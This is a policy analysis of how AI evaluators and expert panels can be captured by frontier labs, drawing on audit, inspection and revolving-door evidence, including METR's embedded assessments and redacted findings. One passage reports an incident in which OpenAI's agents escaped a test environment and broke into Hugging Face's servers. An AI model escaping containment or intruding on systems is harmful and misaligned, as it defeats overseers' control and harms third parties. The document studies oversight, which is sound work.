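Gujarat made parts of the reform permanent in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes new guidelines that require auditors to be assigned at random. EPIC India, a research institute linked to the University of Chicago, adds that someone must double-check the auditors' work. 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study, reports that auditors receive a predetermined fee. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

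### What would carry over to AI

The lesson about incentives should carry over best. Mandatory audits, professional qualifications and a limit on repeat appointments did not produce honest reports while the factory chose and paid the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The lesson matters there because an auditor can still have a reason to please the company even when the law requires the audit.

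Back-checks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. The auditors and the colleges in Gujarat used the same standard methods to measure the same pollutants, so a large difference between their readings was good evidence of a false report. Two honest AI evaluators can disagree because one of them found a better prompt. A lab can preserve an exact copy of a model for a second test, which a factory can't do with its emissions, but the second evaluator's result would not necessarily be correct.

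Copying the bonus directly would therefore be risky. Paying evaluators to agree with a second evaluator would penalise anyone who found an ability the other had missed. It would be better to reward evaluators for positive findings that others can reproduce, and to have a second team try to disprove negative findings. The second team would need access to the version of the model that the lab uses, and at present the lab decides whether to give it.

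Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified assessors. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year, many more than the number of organisations that can test a frontier model for its most dangerous abilities. If there were only three or four candidates, a lab could try to stay on good terms with all of them. Evaluators also need time to learn a lab's systems, and a new draw for every test would waste some of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in fields where this learning takes a lot of effort.

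A lab may also be much more willing than a factory to pay for a false report. In the earlier example, hiding a finding was worth a billion dollars to the lab. A modest fixed fee would do little against a secret offer on that scale unless detection was likely and the penalty serious. Judging by the Gujarat factories, an honest finding will change a lab's behaviour only if the lab expects consequences.

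### A pooled fund with a separate administrator

Kalkar and colleagues have designed a funding system for what they call independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would test AI systems against set requirements. The plan is designed for American law and would stop labs from choosing their own evaluators. Several members of the group work for organisations active in AI evaluation, a field that would benefit from guaranteed funding.

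Companies would have to pay fees in advance into a common fund. The fees would follow a sliding scale and also depend on factors such as the expected workload and the complexity of the assessment. One body would license evaluators and review their work. A fund administrator, housed within that body but governed separately, would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. A public authority would approve its budget and fees, and independent accountants would audit it every year.

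For each assessment, qualified evaluators would submit a plan of the tests they would run. A committee whose members had fixed terms and followed recusal rules would oversee the assignments. It would consider technical quality, expertise and security before comparing prices, and could rotate among evaluators when several were suitable. The lab could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not choose the replacement.

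The administrator would pay evaluators when they reached agreed milestones, such as completing data collection or delivering the final assessment. Payment would not depend on whether the results were favourable or how many failures the evaluators found, so the administrator would not need to see the findings. Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

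Like the Gujarat reform, this separates payment from the choice of evaluator, but it replaces random assignment with a committee's judgement. That seems sensible where evaluators differ greatly in skill, since a random draw could send a cybersecurity model to a team that mainly knows biology. But a lab that could influence the committee could get a lenient evaluator for every assessment without approaching any evaluator. A draw among the few best-qualified bidders would preserve most of the benefit of expertise and make the selection harder to rig.

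The plan borrows from existing arrangements. American public companies must pay fees to the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Kalkar and colleagues contrast such compulsory fees with the funding of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, and the trustees must consent before anyone can end a member's contract. Meta cannot take back the money already in the trust, but the board still depends on the company for more.

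Compulsory fees would still leave some reasons to be lenient. If a few labs provided most of the income and fees rose with the amount of testing, a long halt in training would cut the fund's revenue, giving the administrator a financial interest in continued training. The reserve that Kalkar and colleagues recommend would help, as would fees that labs still owed during a halt.

An international version would be harder to create, because the UN has no power to tax labs. States could agree by treaty to collect the fees and pass them on, but the governments of the countries with the largest labs would then control most of the money. One of these governments could respond to an unwelcome finding by paying late, so the treaty would need to require payment well before the assessments began.

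### Inspectors on loan

A panel that wanted to do its own testing would need specialists, most of whom already work for labs or governments. Borrowing them would be quick and cheap, but the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq show how this can go wrong.

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM relied largely on experts whom governments lent and continued to pay. Governments also supplied intelligence and surveillance equipment that the UN did not have. This help was valuable because the inspectors needed to find out how Iraq was hiding parts of its programmes.

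Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence for its own purposes. American officials then told The New York Times that US spies had worked undercover on inspection teams. In March, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for any country, and US officials said they had meant their support to help the inspections.

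These reports concerned what the United States learned through UNSCOM. They did not show that lent staff had falsified UNSCOM's findings, so the case does not clearly meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. But the revelations severely damaged UNSCOM by making it much harder to defend as impartial. Its inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let them return, though the revelations were not the only reason for the breakdown.

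In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The UN employed and paid the new inspectors, and its Charter barred them from taking instructions from any government. UNMOVIC was funded by a 0.8% share of Iraq's oil sales under the UN's oil-for-food programme. UNSCOM had depended heavily on governments' contributions in its early years, but it too had received oil money since the programme began in 1996, so employment changed more than funding did. UNMOVIC's head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them the inspectors' information in exchange.

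UNMOVIC soon came under great pressure. In March 2003, shortly before the United States invaded Iraq, Blix told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of the mobile biological weapons factories that American officials had described. Investigators found none after the invasion either. UN contracts may have helped the inspectors resist the pressure, although Blix's independence and the divisions within the Security Council probably helped too.

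For an AI panel, the closest parallel to the spying would be the theft of a lab's secrets. If an American institute lent staff to an international team testing a Chinese model, China could reasonably fear that they would take home details of how the model worked. The United States would have the same fear if the roles were reversed. This fear would also give a state that wanted to avoid an assessment a respectable excuse for refusing entry.

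The UN panel does not appear to have this problem, since its secretariat's staff come from within the UN system. According to the United Nations, the panel's members have also formally promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But the UN does not pay them, so they all depend on other income while they serve, and the promise does not change who employs them.

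An AI panel that did its own testing could put its evaluators on its own payroll, as UNMOVIC did. It would have to compete with lab salaries, which would be difficult on a budget that depends on voluntary contributions. If it had to borrow an expert, it could pay their salary during the loan and keep them away from models made by labs in their home country or its main competitors. The expert would still expect to return to their old employer afterwards.

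## Staff who move between labs and assessment bodies

Writers on regulation use the term "revolving door" for the movement of staff between an overseeing body and the organisations it oversees. An expert on loan knows who the next employer will be, and an assessor with a permanent post may hope that theirs will be a lab. The revolving door can affect a finding without any explicit agreement, so, as De Chiara and Schwarz point out, a whistleblower may have nothing to expose.

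### Two predictions about a hoped-for job

Assessors who want to work for a lab might go easy on it to win its favour, or they might assess it strictly to show their skill. DeHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, call the first prediction the "rent-seeking" hypothesis and the second the "human capital" hypothesis.

Which of them holds should depend on what the employer wants. A company that wants influence over an agency has reason to hire someone friendly, while one that needs to understand the agency's rules has reason to hire someone who has applied them well. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* provides some support for the second motive. Companies appointed 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators, on average, when the rules they faced became substantially more restrictive (by one standard deviation).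 Knowledge of the rules is most useful at such a time, though influence over the regulator would be too.

Having worked at a lab and wanting a future job at one are separate concerns, and a rule aimed at the first can miss the second, or the reverse. An assessor who used to work at a lab may sympathise with it without wanting to go back, and someone who has never worked at a lab may badly want to.

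### Examiners, analysts, lawyers and inspectors

The best evidence comes from other fields. The largest study is about US patent examiners, many of whom leave for law firms that file patent applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office allocates applications roughly at random within each specialism, so examiners could not pick easy applications from firms they liked.

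Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Their grant rates were also 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the eventual employer's ZIP code, which they might have hoped to join. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring, which is hard to explain if examiners merely liked certain firms. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. Other inventors cited patents granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often than comparable ones, which suggests the examiners had lowered their standards.

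Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, found a similar bias among credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. They used other agencies' ratings to estimate what rating each company would otherwise have received, then checked whether the departing analysts' ratings had drifted from that estimate. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, and those ratings became less informative about the companies' credit. The analysts showed no sign of inflating ratings for the other companies they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann put this modest effect at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

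DeHaan and colleagues got a different result for lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. When a case involved damages, the SEC collected more if the lawyer later left for such a firm, whereas lawyers seeking favour would be expected to collect less. The leavers did not differ from other lawyers on the study's two other measures of strictness, which were whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

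The departing lawyers who joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC had been stricter on all three measures. When the new firm was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than the 50th, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. Some outcomes did not fit the human capital hypothesis. They were weaker when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when their new firm employed many former SEC staff.

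Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied the attitudes and behaviour of Australian nursing home inspectors. Inspectors who hoped for a job in the industry identified with it more and sympathised more with homes that struggled to meet the standards. Those who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough in their attitudes to enforcement. But attitudes and careers explained little of how tough the inspectors actually were. DeHaan and colleagues likewise found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and the others, in a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairings. So the evidence that past employment changes decisions is weaker than the evidence about future employment, although neither study examined anyone who had come straight from the company under assessment.

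### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. The SEC study mostly compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed, while the patent and credit studies looked at whether people treated a future employer better than everyone else. An assessor could be stricter than colleagues in general and still make an exception for one firm. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) found something like this among rating analysts whom investment banks hired, who were more accurate overall but biased towards future employers. According to ProMarket, Kempf considers it rare for analysts to rate a future employer before they move.

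The employers also had different interests. SEC lawyers usually went to firms that defend accused companies, and strict enforcement brings those firms more work. Patent firms, by contrast, want their clients' applications to succeed, and rated companies want high credit ratings. A lab that hires an assessor is like a rated company, because it gains directly from a lenient assessment.

The amount of discretion staff have also matters. Supervisors must approve junior patent examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp, and a generous grant is hard to tell from any other. The SEC lawyers worked on cases already in court, where a judge and often the press could see what they did. Any leniency may have come earlier, in decisions not to bring a case. DeHaan and colleagues could not examine those decisions because the SEC does not release the data.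 Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made the same objection in The New York Times, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation.

AI assessors have a good deal of hidden discretion. If an assessor stops looking for a dangerous ability after two weeks instead of four, nobody else may know what the extra weeks would have found. Strictness is easier to show off, at least when it produces something the lab can use. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI publicised the discovery. People who find flaws like these are obvious candidates for a job at a lab. A lab is less likely to be grateful for a finding that halted its training, however skilful the work. The human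 capital hypothesis therefore seems most plausible for routine testing and least plausible for the decisions an interested party would most want to influence.

### Moves in AI

People have moved between labs and assessment bodies in both directions. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He later worked at CAISI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose safety committee oversees safety practices across the company. The foundation's announcement described his CAISI role in the present tense, so there may have been little or no gap between the two posts.

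Collin Burns's move into government lasted only days. Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was about to lead CAISI in April 2026 when the Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a scientist and former Energy Department official. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

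At least two researchers have gone from the UK AI Security Institute to OpenAI. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic, then at the institute, and then on monitoring AI agents at OpenAI, according to a biography on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS also reports that Ollie Matthews joined OpenAI's alignment team after working on the institute's control team, which studies how to limit the harm a misbehaving model can do. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024 and is now at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

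Some publicized moves have little to do with assessment. Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, told Axios in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to work on policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*). He had not been assessing OpenAI's models, though his knowledge of Washington may be valuable to the company.

None of these moves shows that anyone was lenient, since a lab might hire an assessor whether or not that person had favored it. Nor do a few reported cases show how common such moves are. To look for bias, a researcher would need to compare each assessor's judgments of the future employer's models with others' judgments of the same models, as Cornaggia and colleagues did with credit ratings. CAISI tests models in teams and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center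 for AI safety* (2026), so outsiders cannot make this comparison for American assessors.

The people who leave have other good reasons to go. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News reports that CAISI has had no permanent director since Fall resigned after a few months. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said its staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office. A career there depends on the government as well as on the labs, and an assessor might soften a finding to please either.

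Departures to labs can weaken an assessment body even if everyone who leaves was honest. Makkai and Braithwaite found that tougher inspectors were more likely than softer ones to leave their agency. If labs hire the most thorough assessors, those who remain may miss more. A lab could deliberately cause this with ordinary, generous job offers.

Such moves may also have some benefit for safety, because former assessors know what outside evaluators need and can help them from within, but only as far as the lab allows. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a serious incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that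 the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

### Whether a delay removes the temptation

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they can move between a lab and a body that assesses it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends such periods in both directions for people who audit labs. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that the rules would bind, including METR and Apollo Research.

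The case for making assessors wait before joining a lab depends on two assumptions. The first, that assessors think about lab jobs while they are still assessing, is easy to believe, given how staff move between labs and assessment bodies and the finding that patent examiners were most generous when firms were hiring. The second, that the prospect of a lab job makes assessors lenient, is less certain, but AI assessment is more like the work of the patent office and the rating agencies than like the SEC's court cases.

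The weakest assumption is that a delay makes the prospect of a job at a lab much less attractive. Someone who discounts future income by 10% a year values a job that starts in a year only 9% less than the same job now, and one that starts in two years 17% less. In the earlier example, a member received 10 cents of value from each dollar a lab spent, and that figure had to fall to 0.8 cents before capture stopped paying. A one-year delay would reduce it to about 9 cents, or to about 4.5 cents if the delay also halved the chance that the job would still be there.

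A one-year wait before an assessor can join a lab deters leniency mainly by making the job uncertain. The lab's managers may change during the year, or it may no longer need the person's skills. Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly, so the wait probably harms an AI assessor's job prospects more than it would a lawyer's. But this also makes the rule harder on honest assessors. And a lab that wants other assessors to see that it rewards leniency has a reason to keep its informal promises, even after a long wait.

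A one-year ban may also shift the timing of the bias, because analysts who knew about the ban might start being generous a year earlier. The ban would otherwise seem to cover the dangerous period, since Kempf's results, as ProMarket describes them, are consistent with earlier research that found bias in analysts' last year before moving.

Many existing rules do not prevent the move. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for the firm's clients for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* observed that he could still advise colleagues behind the scenes. This kind of rule limits the use of old contacts but does little about leniency before departure, because the official can start the new job at once. Khuzami has denied that the revolving door weakens enforcement, citing academic research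 on SEC lawyers' careers.

Cooling-off periods can also protect the lab. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest writing them into embedded evaluators' contracts to protect trade secrets. If such a contract barred evaluators only from joining the lab's competitors, the lab they had just assessed would become their most obvious next employer, so a clause meant to protect independence has to cover that lab.

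The argument for a waiting period for people coming from a lab rests more on common sense than on measured effects. It would be odd to let someone lead an assessment of a model they helped build a month ago. But the evidence does not justify keeping all former lab staff out for years, and many of the people who understand frontier models have worked at a lab. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a long wait would be too restrictive, recent lab employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might then be a front for the subcontractor. Acting as a front would be riskier for lead auditors if they had to sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

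A published rule would also limit a government's freedom to decide case by case which past employers are acceptable. Burns had worked at two labs, but the reported objection concerned only one. Under a rule set in advance, he would have known before accepting the post whether he was eligible, and a government could not have used it to exclude staff from a lab it disliked while admitting staff from another.

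### Members who have no salary to give up

Officials accept some limits on what they do after leaving office in return for a salary. Members of the UN panel are unpaid and keep their other jobs, so they would be accepting such limits without the salary. Under a temporary ban on joining a lab after serving, a professor who spends a few hours a week on the panel would have to turn down a full-time lab job and, depending on the ban's wording, might also have to turn down consulting or a sabbatical there. For members who already work at technology companies, a ban on joining one later would achieve nothing while they kept their current jobs.

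The restriction should depend on what the member did. The UN panel summarises published research, and a single member has few chances to do one lab a large favour. It may be enough for its members to announce any job or paid work they accept from a lab within, say, two years of leaving. The SEC similarly requires former staff to file a notice if they represent a client before the agency within two years of leaving. Such notices inform the public without delaying anyone. Chicago Booth cites a POGO study that counted 789 of them in five years, some filed within days of the person leaving.

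A panel whose findings could halt training would need stronger safeguards than this. Even if its members worked part-time, one vote on a model could matter more to a lab than all the routine decisions an official makes in a career. It would be reasonable to bar anyone who took part in a decision about a lab's model from working for that lab for a year or two afterwards, and to tell candidates about this restriction before they apply.

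### Paying people to wait

The main objection to long bans is that they will deter good candidates. Tabakovic and Wollmann, despite finding a large bias, warn that restricting later jobs could dissuade talented people from becoming patent examiners, and that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. When they wrote, an examiner with two years' experience typically earned about $75,000 to $104,000 a year, and a new patent attorney could earn as much as $160,000. The pay gap between a public institute and a frontier lab can be much wider, so a ban can cost an AI assessor more in lost pay. Makkai and Braithwaite call restrictions on movement a flawed policy because they think capture depends more on the situation than on a person's career history.

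An assessment body could pay people while they wait to join a lab, but this soon becomes expensive. Suppose ten assessors leave each year for lab jobs that pay $1 million, and the body had been paying them $200,000 each. Matching their lab salaries for a year would cost $10 million, which is CAISI's entire annual budget. Continuing their old salaries would cost $2 million, but each person would still lose $800,000 by waiting. The body could reduce the cost by starting the one-year wait when a person last assessed the lab. Someone who had spent the past eight months on other work would then wait only four more. A part-time member with a university salary would need little or no compensation for staying in that job.

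The ban would be easier to accept if it covered only labs that the person had assessed. This limit also fits the evidence from the credit analysts, who favoured their future employers but not the other companies they rated. An assessor who had worked only on Google's models could join OpenAI immediately. But stopping one lab's model benefits its competitors, so an assessor hoping for a job at OpenAI might be too harsh on Google. When a finding could stop a model, the ban would have to include direct rivals as well, and with so few frontier labs, that would be most of the field. For ordinary tests, where a rival gains little from a bad result, the narrower ban should be enough.

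Another option, already used in US law, does not require a waiting period. Since 2010, credit rating agencies have had to disclose when analysts move to organisations they helped to rate, and to review the earlier ratings. Researchers have also used these disclosures to study such moves. An AI panel could do the same whenever a member joined a lab, by having people with no part in the original finding re-examine the evidence and, if possible, repeat the tests on a stored copy of the model. This would make leniency more likely to be exposed, with little risk to honest assessors. The review would come too late to stop a model that the panel had wrongly cleared months before, so a second team should start reviewing the most consequential findings before anyone changes jobs.

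## Dependence on labs for access and expertise

A second team can re-examine an old finding about a model only if the lab grants access to the model again. The lab also decides which version outsiders see, how long they can use it, which records they get and often what they may publish. A panel can therefore reach the conclusion a lab wants even if its members have done nothing wrong and the lab has not paid, threatened or recruited any of them. This is information capture if the lab restricts access to produce that conclusion, but the same restrictions can also protect trade secrets or keep a dangerous model secure.

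### From the lab to the panel's report

Labs hold the models, data and logs that testers need. Kalkar and colleagues argue that labs therefore largely control what outsiders assess, who runs the tests, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

Labs' influence begins when they decide whether to invite an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues warn that labs may be more willing to commission an assessment when they expect a favourable result. The choice of model also matters, because a finding applies to one version of a model in one setting. If an evaluator tests only the version that customers use, a panel learns little about a stronger one that the lab keeps for its own staff.

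Finding nothing is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability when evaluators have had less time to look. Suppose a model has such an ability, and a good team would take four weeks on average to find it, with the same chance of success each day. An honest team would find the ability 22% of the time in one week, 53% in three weeks and 94% in eleven. If a panel initially put the chance that the model had the ability at 50%, a clean result after one week should lower its estimate only to 44%, while one after eleven weeks should lower it to 6%. A panel that knew only that evaluators had found nothing could not tell which estimate was right.

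The problem is worse if the lab can block publication. If it invited three teams for three weeks each and could suppress any report, there would be an 85% chance that at least one team found nothing and gave the lab a clean report to publish. Charnock and colleagues would prefer a guarantee that labs cannot block publication, but they consider an exit clause of this kind as a way to persuade labs to take part. Under that clause, the public would still learn the purpose and dates of each assessment, so a panel that knew of three assessments but had only one report could ask about the other two.

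The UN panel comes at the end of this chain because it runs no tests of its own. Tucker and colleagues criticise its preliminary report for warning about developers' self-assessment while relying on their evidence. The two examples they give are benchmark scores and an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling.

METR, the best-known source of such estimates, is an independent nonprofit, but it acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which labs measure use. A figure that depends on a lab's model can therefore seem further removed from the lab when an outside evaluator publishes it, and further still when a UN report cites it.

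The panel could hardly have written about frontier models without such evidence, and labs sometimes publish unwelcome results about their own models. But Tucker and colleagues object that the panel did not explain how it corrected for the source of its evidence. The panel could have stated who supplied each model, who ran the test and what the lab had withheld, and expressed less confidence in results that only the lab could check.

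### METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's visits to two labs in 2026 give an idea of how much access outsiders can get and on what terms. Charnock and colleagues describe the first embedded assessment at a frontier lab, which took place at Anthropic in March. One METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic used to monitor AI agents inside the company. It was a one-off pilot, and METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for another.

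In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI agreed to more so that the evaluators could clarify questions and deal with gaps in their first drafts. They could not run the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

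METR later carried out a larger study at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

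METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. A panel would want to see the rest of the evidence before relying on the figure of two.

Much of that evidence is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published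 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason is credible. Details of how a lab speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors, and if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing them could add to the danger. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any good evidence on this subject. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot judge whether a different interpretation is better, so a panel that cited the estimate would be trusting METR's judgement.

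A lab's choice of words can matter a great deal near a threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which put the central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement was compatible with this, but a panel that had only the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to two. In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

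METR criticised Anthropic even though it depended on the company for access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey, including its sample size. Anthropic still gave METR access for the much larger study three months later. This is good evidence against the simplest concern, that a lab will shut out anyone who criticises it. But METR is well known, so excluding it would attract attention, and a smaller evaluator might have less freedom to criticise a lab.

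METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the same earlier report, notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. An evaluator can therefore review a lab's argument carefully without anyone checking the lab's reasons for secrecy.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn from a lab's employees, who may know things that aren't written down. Charnock and colleagues recommend interviews partly because evaluators can compare what staff say with the official documents. This works only if staff feel free to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether they do.

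OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026, and the reasons are disputed. Korbak says the company told him it was for how he had communicated with METR and, Chan reports, says nobody gave him any more details. OpenAI cites breaches of its policies on sensitive information and denies that safety concerns or speaking out were the reason. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

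OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", but did not describe the violations in more detail. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which account is right, or whether contact with METR contributed to the dismissals of Wang and Balesni.

The three researchers feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI was fully justified, an employee who has read about the case may give an evaluator shorter answers. The evaluator would then lose information but have no redaction to report.

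A lab could reduce this problem by telling its staff in writing what they may share with a named evaluator and through which channels. If the lab later accused someone of breaking these rules, an outside reviewer could compare the person's conduct with what was written. Charnock and colleagues also propose that the agreement between lab and evaluator preserve whistleblowers' legal protections and include exceptions for them in its confidentiality terms.

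### Better terms of access

Charnock and colleagues mostly recommend terms that a lab and an evaluator would settle before work begins. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers in the field. They could request anything else they needed, and the lab could refuse only for a specific reason that it shared with them. This would not prevent every unjustified refusal, but evaluators could list the refusals in their report, and a panel could take them into account.

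Evaluators would also control the text. The lab could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits. Charnock and colleagues describe them as allowing a lab to remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is broad, however, and would probably cover most of what Anthropic redacted from the November study.

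METR had the right to mark important redactions in that study and did so. Readers therefore knew they had only part of the evidence, but could not check the conclusion. A panel whose findings could halt training would need more than marked redactions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that in the most serious cases, evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. Similarly, a few panel members could read the full version in a secure room and tell their colleagues whether the published version summarized it fairly. The rest of the panel would have to trust them, so an interested party would have a strong reason to influence who was chosen.

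The burden of proof also affects what a lab will share. Withholding evidence helps the lab if the panel must prove danger, but hurts it if the lab must prove safety. A rule against favourable findings based on evidence the panel cannot examine might therefore do more to make labs share evidence than a long list of access rights. The rule would also penalise labs with good reasons for secrecy, unless the panel had a secure way to read their material.

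A lab can decline a voluntary agreement. Charnock and colleagues observe that participating labs expose themselves to legal and reputational risks, while labs that refuse avoid scrutiny altogether. Laws can remove the option to refuse, but not all of the new ones do. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 on how organisations can qualify as independent evaluators, but it does not require any developer to use one. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would require large frontier developers to be assessed by a licensed evaluator every six months.

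### How the EU panel can ask for information

The EU's panel has a legal way to seek a lab's records, but it must go through the AI Office. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation for the panel, the rapporteur for a task can ask the office to have the Commission request documents or information from the provider of a general-purpose model. At least a third of the members, currently 20 of 60, must first authorise this. The rapporteur must then show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than the task requires. This may be hard to prove about documents that nobody on the panel has seen.

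The AI Office can refuse a panel request that it considers unnecessary or disproportionate, taking into account the protection of trade secrets, but it has to give the panel its reasons. Even when it accepts that the request is justified, under the regulation it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission but is not required to. After the lab has supplied the information, the office can still refuse to pass it on if it foresees risks to data security or confidentiality.

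The office must process a request within two weeks, but it can ask the rapporteur for more details, and the request does not count as complete until it gets them. It reports its decisions to the board of member states' representatives, but the regulation does not require it to publish them. If it published the number of refusals and the reasons for them, with any secrets removed, outsiders could at least see whether it protected some labs more than others.

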